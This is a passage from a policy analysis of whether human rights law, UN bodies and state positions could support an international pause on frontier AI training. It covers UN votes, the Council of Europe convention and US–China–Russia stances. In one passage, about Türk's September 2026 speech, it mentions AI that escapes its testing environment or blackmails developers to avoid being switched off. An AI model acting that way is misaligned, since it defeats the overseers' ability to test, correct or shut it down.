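Even if all five steps hold, a state would not have to agree to a pause. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and human rights courts usually let governments choose how to protect life. A government could license large training runs, require outside tests or make companies report incidents, and then argue that it had done enough. Anyone claiming that it had to stop development would have to prove that no milder measure could deal with the danger.

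Druzin and colleagues come closest to a pause when they suggest that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential harm. This would shift the burden of proving safety to developers, a change they concede does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of the precautionary approach. Keeping products off the market would also leave the same gap as the EU's AI Act, because companies could still train models for their own use.

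A court can sometimes derive a specific number from a general duty, as has happened in climate law. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it upheld an order for the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges could defend that figure because governments and scientists broadly agreed that developed countries had to cut at least that much. There is no comparable agreement on a safe limit for the amount of computation used in AI development, measured in FLOP.

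The right to life can also be used to argue against a pause. The Human Rights Committee includes life-threatening diseases among the dangers that states should address, and Amodei argues that a pause would delay cures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid both action and inaction. He makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and Druzin and colleagues think AI fits that exception. But for anyone who fears that an authoritarian state would use a pause to build powerful AI first, both pausing and continuing development carry a risk of catastrophe.

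Other rights also count against a pause. A second covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, protects everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom to do research. China has ratified it, but the United States has not. Freedom of expression covers publishing scientific results. Poorer countries might also argue that a cap that preserved richer countries' lead would violate the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986. The United Nations (2020) states in a report that new technologies have "enormous potential" for economic, social and cultural rights.

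None of these rights rules out a pause, because states may limit them. Kriebitz and Corrigan explain that a limit must have a basis in law and be proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as public safety. A temporary cap on the largest training runs should be fairly easy to defend under that test, since it would affect few companies and leave existing models in use.

A research ban would be harder to defend, especially if inspectors had to watch scientists' computers and conversations. In June 2026 Gina Romero, the UN's independent expert on freedom of assembly and association, presented a report on how digital surveillance discourages people from exercising their rights (Ghosh, 2026, *On the State's Radar*). Monitoring scientists could have a similar effect on those who were doing nothing wrong.

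### What UN officials have asked for

UN officials have asked for halts to particular kinds of AI. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on robots that can select and kill people without human intervention. His proposal covered testing and production as well as use, so it would have restricted development, but only of one type of weapon.

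In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until there were adequate safeguards. She also wanted governments to ban AI applications that can't comply with human rights law. Her concern was how people use AI, such as to identify faces in public places, so a company could have obeyed the moratorium while training ever more capable models, as long as it did not sell or use them in ways that posed such a risk. The UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* likewise says that certain "applications" of new technologies are incompatible with human rights law.

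According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR's June 2026 report recommends that governments regulate everyone in the AI supply chain, including developers and infrastructure providers, and require independent audits and continuous monitoring. It also recommends that national supervisors have investigative and enforcement powers in riskier areas. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that OHCHR wants states to remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive trade-secret claims.

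Some of those powers would be useful during a pause. For example, an official who can order an audit could ask for a company's training records. But where OHCHR applies the precautionary principle, it recommends a limit on use, like Bachelet's. It recommends refraining from or prohibiting the deployment of AI in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and the armed forces.

Türk went further in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). He asked countries that host AI or are part of its supply chain to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification (UNOG, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk's Global Update*).

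Türk's speech gave one clue to where a red line might be drawn. He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful". If states made companies stop training whenever a model did such things, the rule would be a form of pacing, but companies could still build more capable models that behaved well in tests. The prohibition Türk explicitly supported was on weapons that can kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI*.

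On 14 September he followed up with a letter to states and AI companies. He urged them to use multilateral forums to "chart a path for action" on frontier models, according to Arab News' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*. The Greek news site Insider reports that he called self-regulation an urgent first step but not enough by itself. He wanted the few countries that host leading developers to align their rules, so that competition would not weaken those rules.

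News accounts of the speech and the letter mention no call for a pause on AI development. Former High Commissioner Mary Robinson, who served from 1997 to 2002, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Any of the UN's dozens of independent experts could also call for a pause without the Council's approval. This might attract attention, but it would not commit the Council or any government.

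### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the UN and the European Union, has gone further than the UN bodies by producing a treaty. Druzin and colleagues describe its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention binds a state only after ratification, so the American signature alone does not commit the United States to carry it out. China took no part in the negotiations.

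Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and the article, like Bachelet's appeal, covers uses of AI rather than its development.

The convention's exemptions would cause more trouble for anyone using it to enforce a pause. Its rules generally don't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model in training would often be exempt. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside its scope altogether. A state could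 claim the security or defence exemption for a secret project.

Parties report on what they have done and meet to discuss it, but the convention provides no international inspectors. It also lets each party decide whether to apply the obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

### What this route could add to a pause

Human rights law could help a government defend a pause it already wanted. Suppose a state stopped foreign companies from selling new AI models on its territory, and their home governments complained that this broke trade rules. Druzin and colleagues note that in a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body let governments rely in good faith on respected minority scientific opinion when setting health policy. That reasoning might protect a pause from some legal challenges, even if the precautionary principle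 does not require a pause.

The UN's independent experts could help people who report violations. If a government arrested a researcher for revealing a covert project, an expert could write to the government and publicise the case. Even this modest protection would be useful, although a government willing to hide a data center might well ignore the letter. The experts could also object if a government used a research ban as an excuse to spy on its critics.

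The Council could also host talks on a new treaty. Kriebitz and Corrigan want it to start discussions on a convention on AI, data and human rights. More than 50 experts helped prepare a draft, which would prohibit harmful uses of AI. To support a pause, negotiators would have to add limits on training and create an inspectorate, and states would still have to ratify the result.

Existing UN human rights procedures could not replace chip counts or access to data center logs, and they work far too slowly to stop a training run. The islanders in *Daniel Billy* complained to the Human Rights Committee in 2019 and got a decision in 2022. Country reviews are even slower, and a state reviewed just before a two-year pause would not be reviewed again until the pause was over.

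## How do the main AI states treat UN human rights bodies?

The United States has largely stopped cooperating with UN human rights bodies. China takes part in them but fights any scrutiny of its own conduct, and Russia accuses them of serving the West. The United Kingdom, India and the EU's members still work with them, though they sometimes complain. The history of arms control gives little support to the idea that governments that reject these bodies would also reject a pause on AI development.

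### Where each state stands

The two main UN human rights treaties are the covenant on civil and political rights (the civil covenant) and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights (the economic and social covenant). A state can join by ratification or accession, which have the same effect. In 2026, the United Nations counts 175 parties to the civil covenant and 173 to the economic and social covenant.

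| State | Civil covenant | Economic and social covenant | Human Rights Council, late 2026 | Latest completed country review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified | Not a member; stopped taking part in 2025 | November 2020; stayed away in November 2025 |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified 2001 | Member until 31 December 2026 | January 2024 |
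| Russia | Ratified 1973 | Ratified 1973 | Not a member since 2022 | November 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1976 | Ratified 1976 | Member until the end of 2028 | November 2022 |
| India | Acceded 1979 | Acceded 1979 | Member until the end of 2028 | November 2022 |
| EU members | All 27 are parties | All 27 are parties | Nine are members | Varies, mostly since late 2022 |

Russia has ratified both covenants, so ratification is a poor guide to how a government gets on with the people who monitor these treaties.

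The journalist Mark Magnier reported that China won its current seat on the UN Human Rights Council in an uncontested vote in October 2023. China got the fewest votes of the Asian candidates, and a Human Rights Watch official took this as a sign that it would have lost a contested election. Council rules bar a state from serving more than two terms in a row, so China has to leave at the end of 2026 whatever other governments think of it.

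### Why the United States left

The United States gave up its seat on the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, halfway through its term. It was a member again from 2022 to 2024. President Trump ended its participation again in February 2025. Its term had already expired, so it gave up only its place as an observer, a role in which any UN member can attend and speak.

The administration accused the Council of bias against Israel, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). The Council has a permanent agenda item on Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, but none on any other country's conduct. American officials also complain that governments with terrible human rights records win seats and then protect each other. Presidents of both parties have made these complaints, but Democratic presidents have generally preferred to keep the United States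 on the Council while making them.

In August 2025 the US administration announced that it would skip its country review at the UN Human Rights Council. The State Department said that taking part would imply approval of the Council and its work. No American delegation attended the review that November. Only Israel had missed its review before, in January 2013, and it attended a rescheduled one that October.

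The sovereignty argument goes further than the complaint about bias. In July 2026, after the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody, Jeff Bartos, an American ambassador to the UN, accused him of lecturing "free, sovereign democracies like the United States" for enforcing their laws and securing their borders. Later in the same meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly*, an American delegate said that the UN "must serve its member states, not dictate to them". He was objecting to the UN's development goals, although they are not binding.

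A fairer agenda could in principle resolve the complaint of bias, but it would not satisfy people who object to any international body judging what Americans do at home. They would have the same objection to international inspectors at an American AI laboratory.

Some of this long predates Trump. The encyclopedia article *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* notes that American governments have consistently been more reluctant to recognise rights to health, education and a minimum standard of living. President Carter signed the covenant in 1977, but the Senate has never approved it.

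The UN loses money when the United States is displeased with it. The United States owes nearly $4 billion in regular dues and peacekeeping contributions, according to AP's *UN human rights chief wins second term* (2026), and Türk's office has had to cut staff. If the inspectorate for an AI pause depended on the ordinary UN budget, one unhappy member could shut down much of its work by not paying.

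The United States remains partly in the UN human rights system. It is still bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and it still speaks and votes on human rights in the General Assembly.

### Why China takes part and resists

China's government holds that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs, and it regards most criticism of its human rights record as interference. It also argues that development comes first, because hungry people cannot make much use of other rights. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped poverty since the late 1970s, and Chinese diplomats present this as the country's main human rights achievement. Putting development first fits the covenant on economic and social rights, which China has ratified, much better than the one on civil and political rights.

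China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*. It has not ratified the covenant, and its officials have said for years that they are still reforming Chinese law to prepare for ratification. After 28 years, this is hard to fully believe. The covenant protects genuine elections, free association and independent courts, which would all weaken the Communist Party's control. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao, where Britain and Portugal accepted it before handing the territories back.

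The clearest test of China's influence came in 2022. On 31 August, minutes before her term ended, Türk's predecessor Michelle Bachelet published a report on Xinjiang, a region in western China. It found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries then asked the Council only to debate the report, not to open an inquiry or condemn anyone.

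The Council refused to hold the debate on 6 October, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. The Star's *UN body, in rare move, rejects debate* (2022) calls the decision rare. China's ambassador had warned other developing countries that they could be targeted next. Many of them voted with China, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal, while India, Brazil and Mexico abstained.

China also tends to vote against inquiries into other governments. In 2023, for example, it and seven other Council members opposed extending the work of the UN's independent expert on Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Human Rights Council Extends Mandate of Iran Rapporteur on Human Rights*. The extension passed with 23 votes.

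The UN's own officials have made little headway with China. AFP's *UN rights chief unhappy with China's failure to improve Uyghur rights* (2026) reported that Türk told the Council in February 2026 that he deplored the lack of follow-up on Xinjiang and Tibet. But China attended its country review in 2024 and reports to the committees for the treaties it has ratified. The United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) also includes China's delegate on the speakers' list for that session, held in September and October 2026.

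### Russia, and the states that still cooperate

The General Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council on 7 April 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The vote was 93 to 24 with 58 abstentions. Abstentions don't count toward the required two-thirds majority, so the motion passed easily. China voted against it and India abstained. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Council. It stood for election again in October 2023 and lost.

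Russian diplomats say that Western governments use human rights as a political weapon. In July 2026 the deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Türk and his office of promoting Western interests "under the pretext of concern for human rights". He said they accused Russia without gathering evidence and ignored dozens of Russian appeals on subjects such as the treatment of the Ukrainian Orthodox Church. Russia has obvious reasons to say this, since it is under investigation for its conduct in a war. It nevertheless attended its country review in November 2023 and remains a party to both covenants.

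Russia's attitude matters less to a pause than those of the other two, because it has little of the world's AI computing power.

India and the United Kingdom sit on the UN Human Rights Council. India generally cooperates but rejects outside comment on Kashmir, and it dismissed a 2018 UN report on the territory as biased. EU governments are the most reliable defenders of the UN human rights system.

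### The vote on Türk's second term

All these attitudes were on display on 24 July 2026, when the General Assembly decided whether to keep Türk for another four years. Four years earlier the Assembly had approved him by consensus and then applauded, as AP reported at the time. This time delegates voted three times, with the results given in the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*:

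| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the decision by a week (United States) | 27 | 63 | 47 |
| Extend Türk's term only to the end of 2026 (Russia) | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Give Türk a second four-year term (Secretary-General) | 144 | 10 | 13 |

Ten states opposed the final proposal to reappoint Volker Türk: Argentina, Burkina Faso, Israel, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Russia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. Another 26 states did not vote on it (Ultes, 2026, *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*).

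Some objections were procedural. Delegates had received the formal proposal only two days earlier, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was due to leave office in December. Russia argued that his successor should choose the High Commissioner. The United States called the process "classic UN cronyism" and threatened to reassess its engagement and funding. Ecuador, Paraguay and Peru shared some of the procedural concerns but abstained.

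The American and Russian complaints about Türk himself contradict each other. Bartos said he attacked free democracies and went easy on dictatorships, while Chumakov said he served the West. Ireland, speaking for the EU, replied that he had done the job objectively and with integrity.

China voted to extend Türk's mandate (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*) but did not explain why during the debate. Richardson (2026), who helps to run a network of Chinese human rights defenders and is a long-standing critic of Beijing, offers one possible explanation in *A New – and Old – China Human Rights Agenda at the United Nations*. In her view, Türk's occasional criticism has caused China's government "no real discomfort" because he chose to talk to officials in private and rarely met their victims. China may also have wanted to look like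 a supporter of the UN on a day when the United States was threatening the organisation. Neither motive would make China more willing to let investigators in.

China backed Türk, the UN human rights chief, even though he criticises it. CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief* notes that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Syria also voted for him, although all three are under active UN scrutiny. It suggests that a government can resent one investigation and still value a working relationship with the High Commissioner's office.

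The vote provides almost no evidence of states' views on AI, because Türk's warning about existential risk came more than six weeks later, and the speakers who opposed him in July talked about Gaza, Ukraine, Cuba, Iran and immigration.

### Would governments that reject these bodies reject a pause?

A pause run by UN human rights bodies would probably fail. The United States has withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, and China has gathered enough votes there to block even a debate. These two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so a pause without them would leave most frontier development unaffected.

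Nobody has seriously proposed giving UN human rights bodies the job of enforcing a pause. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, has its own council and inspectors. The argument must therefore be that the same attitudes would defeat any agreement with foreign inspectors, which is more plausible. A government that objects to a UN official commenting on its immigration policy will not welcome Chinese engineers in its data centers, and a government that describes a debate about Xinjiang as interference could describe a search for undeclared chips the same way.

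Arms control is the best evidence against this. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about human rights throughout the Cold War and still agreed to limit their weapons. They relied on satellites to verify their first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972. The December 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range land-based missiles went much further, with American inspectors stationed at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah to watch what left the gates.

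The United States and the Soviet Union continued to argue over human rights while they were completing the missile treaty. At the Moscow summit on 30 May 1988, President Reagan met Soviet dissidents at the American ambassador's residence. Two days later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged the documents that brought the treaty into force.

The dates of ratification also count against any simple link between ratifying the human rights covenants and accepting arms inspections. The Soviet Union ratified both covenants in 1973 but resisted intrusive inspections until the second half of the 1980s. The United States had ratified neither covenant when it agreed to let Soviet inspectors into its missile plants under the 1987 treaty.

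The United States, China and Russia all accept routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though China objects to interference.

The difference probably comes from what governments get in return. A government that submits to a human rights review exposes itself to criticism and gains little from seeing a rival criticised. Under an arms agreement, it gives up some secrecy but learns whether a dangerous rival has stopped building a weapon. A verified pause would offer the same kind of exchange as an arms agreement, at least for governments that believe advanced AI threatens them.

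According to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, China favours cooperation among states with no role for civil society, while the Trump administration prefers bilateral arrangements to multilateral ones. Both would find a deal negotiated between their governments easier to accept than the judgement of independent UN experts, though smaller countries might like such a deal much less.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because an AI data center may hold police systems. Inspectors could count missiles without touching the human rights dispute, but inspectors who check what the chips are doing could find evidence of repression. A government that fears this would have one more reason to keep them out. Negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting inspectors to reporting on training runs and chips, and by keeping them separate from the human rights bodies. I know of no treaty that has tried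 this for computing.

### Risse's trilemma

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, gives a different reason for pessimism. He argues that regulation of AI can serve human rights only if a regulator has three things at once:

- Governance reach is the practical ability to make rules for the main AI developers and enforce them.
- Technological power means that much of the frontier development, computing and data is within the regulator's jurisdiction.
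- Rights commitment is a dedication to human rights, built into institutions, that binds the state as well as companies.

He finds that each of the three big regulatory powers has at most two. China has reach and technology, but it sets its rules aside whenever they conflict with party control. He cites Xinjiang, where the authorities have combined facial recognition, DNA collection and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs. The United States has the technology but little governance, partly because the Trump administration cancelled Biden's main AI order in January 2025. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights, and its rules influence foreign companies that want to sell there, but few frontier models come from Europe.

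Risse calls this a trilemma, although he accepts that it is not a logical one, because each power could acquire what it lacks. He thinks they probably won't do so soon, and in the meantime other countries have to choose among three flawed models.

His closing claim that all three have ratified the human rights framework is inaccurate. The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two covenants, and the EU itself is a party to neither, though its member states are parties to both.

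Risse's trilemma is a weaker objection to a pause than it first appears, because it is about regulating AI in the interest of human rights, which takes more than capping training. The United States and China together control most of the technology, and each could stop its own companies if it decided to. American governance is weak largely because Congress and the president have chosen not to regulate, and a new law could change that faster than Europe could build a frontier AI industry.

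A commitment to rights matters much more if the pause bans research, because a government could use the monitoring of scientists to target its critics. So Risse's argument is more relevant to how much harm a pause might do than to whether it could work.

Risse thinks a global moratorium on frontier AI development would be sensible, but he concedes that calling for one without a theory of how to achieve it "is not a prescription; it is a wish". He would start with smaller commitments, such as mandatory reporting of serious AI failures, modelled on aviation, and a ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance. He also warns against delay. Governments could negotiate limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s partly because few countries had them yet, and he expects AI to become harder to control as economies and governments come to depend on it.

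## What limits on AI development have the main AI states accepted or refused?

No major AI state has accepted an international limit on how capable its AI systems may become. The United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. China wants the UN to lead AI governance and says people must be able to stop AI, but it has not offered a limit of its own. Russia promotes wider access to AI and opposes new limits on military uses of AI. The United States and China have held a dialogue on AI since September 2026, but neither has reported discussing a cap on training.

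Governments have so far accepted limits mostly through speeches, declarations and votes in the UN General Assembly, none of which legally binds them. The main treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, mostly exempts development.

### What the United States has refused

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

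The same month, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026), the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace raised two objections at the General Assembly: authoritarian governments might influence the international bodies in charge, and the United States, as the leading AI country, intended to speed up innovation. Negotiators could try to meet the first objection by giving democracies a veto or a majority on the council that runs a pause. Changing the council's membership would not meet the second, because a pause is meant to slow innovation.

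The administration accepts some international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke in 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would help. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so better checks on them would require it to give up little, whereas a pause on AI would stop work in which it leads the world.

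In September 2026, Trump spoke against restraining AI but also endorsed some controls on it. In the middle of the month, just after Amodei had called for pacing, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits and called it morally binding, but he also promised never to "stifle" AI.

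These positions conflict less than they appear to. Trump seems willing to have American companies check their own work under an overseer he chooses, as long as nobody has to slow down. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), he said at the UN in September that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, makes the more practical argument that nobody could verify China's compliance with a limit. This is a strong objection to a ban on research but a weaker one to a cap on the largest training runs, which leave far more evidence. China would have the same problem verifying American compliance, since it can't see inside American laboratories. The two governments could find out how much access China would allow only by negotiating, so the argument is a better reason to demand inspections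 than to refuse talks.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US government. The order did not limit the size of training runs, but it would have given the government a list of the runs that a pause would need to stop. President Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

American export controls limit AI development in China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has moved to restrict investment there. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, objected to the investment rules in 2024 and said they could divide the world's AI standards. Any agreement on a pause would have to settle what happens to these controls. China would have little reason to accept a cap that left it short of chips, while the United States would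 worry that extra chips could be used in a covert project.

### What China has offered

China argues that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance because every country has a seat there. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. The United States supported that resolution, and China had supported an American resolution on safe AI in March.

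According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), China repeated the case in its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026, which also calls for more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI. China's audience is large, since 118 of the 193 UN member states, mostly poorer countries, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives, according to a UN advisory body cited by Mills. Many of these governments want more access to AI, so China's proposals for them are mainly about spreading the technology.

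The Chinese remark that sounds most like support for a pause came in July 2023, when Fu's predecessor, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that people must be able to press pause at critical moments. He described an ability but did not promise to use it. A government could meet his standard by putting an off switch in every data center and still train larger models. The remark does give other governments a basis for asking China to make sure it can monitor AI work, because a country can't pause work it can't monitor.

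In November 2023, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025, China signed the statement from the Paris AI summit, but the United States did not.

The United States and China were further apart when the Security Council discussed AI again in September 2026, after Amodei's call for pacing. The American representative opposed global governance and said that governments should not shift responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its representative, Fu, said the American position would help "some major powers" keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. CNews, which reported both speeches, mentions no Chinese proposal for a cap or for inspectors.

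China has good reason to be suspicious when an American company asks everyone to slow down, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to keep advanced chips from China. But a cap on training would still let Chinese developers keep catching up, and only a halt to all training would hold them where they are.

China gives up little by supporting restrictions in general while the United States refuses them. Its support would be more convincing if it offered a concession, such as a list of its large data centers on condition that the United States supplied one too. China's domestic law doesn't yet suggest that it would make such an offer. Its 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, which leaves the same gap for internal models as the EU's AI Act.

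### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It did so by consensus, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel assesses the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and presents a yearly report at the Dialogue, where governments, companies and others discuss policy.

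Neither body can impose a limit on development. The resolution that created them restricts both to non-military AI and requires the panel's report to be "non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore estimate how quickly capabilities are growing, but it isn't supposed to recommend a cap. Its findings could still help negotiators, who would otherwise have to rely on estimates from companies and rival governments.

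The Trump administration opposed even this panel. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

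Lovelace called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised the selection as opaque, Shorouk reports. Secretary-General Guterres replied that two UN agencies and the UN's technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations. Capacity-building means helping more countries develop and use AI, so it would not slow the most advanced development and could increase the number of places inspectors would have to watch.

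The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. The next is due in New York in 2027, according to eTrade for all. In September 2026 Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed a joint declaration at the UN calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). The declaration shows that some governments want more control than the two bodies provide, but it doesn't give them that control.

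### How they voted on military AI

Votes at the United Nations suggest that the American position on military AI has hardened. In 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 165 to 2 for a text that encouraged states to address the risks of military AI. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that when a new version came up a year later, the United States voted against it too.

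| Text | Stage | For | Against | Abstained | Main AI states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Russia |
| Military AI | Committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia |
| AI in nuclear command systems | Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | United States, Russia |
| Members of the scientific panel | Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | United States |
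| Russia's draft on the panel and the Dialogue | Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | United States, EU members |

The full Assembly later adopted the nuclear text by 118 votes to 9, with Russia and France among the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet in November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear power may find it easier to accept a promise to one rival than a text written by states without nuclear weapons. The change of president probably also explains part of the American shift.

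Russia's objections have been more consistent. Its UN ambassador sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news (2026). The site also reports that governments recently postponed UN discussions on regulating AI weapons to 2028.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Russia nevertheless sponsored the most disputed UN text on civilian AI in 2026. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved the draft, which supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. China, India and Brazil were among the 79 states that voted for it, and 57 voted against. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

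The number of abstentions is in doubt, though the difference doesn't change the result. Russian officials counted 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47, but it gives the same figure for a separate vote on trade and may have repeated it by mistake.

The draft's 13 points confirm the UN's central role in discussions of AI. They call for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, adds that the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and excludes military uses. Neither account describes a measure that would limit how capable a model can become. Technology transfer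 would give more countries the means to develop AI.

According to Kommersant (2026), the draft also affirms that states should respect, protect and promote human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle. This wording is broad enough to include training, but it creates no way to check compliance. Four of the five sponsors had also voted in July against a second term for the UN's human rights chief, who monitors whether states respect those rights.

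The European Union strongly supports UN human rights bodies but opposed the draft on procedural grounds. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus, and the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

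RAPSI reports that critics accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the summary of the first Global Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most disputed passages during the talks. Chumakov, its deputy ambassador, believes the remaining objections were pretexts and that Western states did not want to commit to sharing technology or helping poorer countries.

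He may be partly right, since American chip controls are hard to reconcile with technology transfer. But some countries outside the Western group also had reservations. Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. In committee, 58% of the votes for and against were in favor, and an ordinary resolution needs only a simple majority. Even if the Assembly adopts the draft, no state will have to stop or report a training run.

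The vote shows how hard it would be to negotiate a pause among all UN members. They could not agree on a text with no cap, inspectors or penalties, although a sponsor less isolated than Russia might have found more support. The vote is poor evidence of how states would vote on a pause, because the draft did not propose one. Some governments that opposed the draft might support a limit, and many that supported it want more AI development at home.

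Russia would probably also resist the inspections that a pause requires, because inspectors would need access to data that governments consider a sovereign matter. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Putin offered other countries cooperation on AI, provided it respected national sovereignty and protected data, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

### From the September summit to Shenzhen

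The most important talks for a pause are between the United States and China. Their first formal talks on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no limit on development. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

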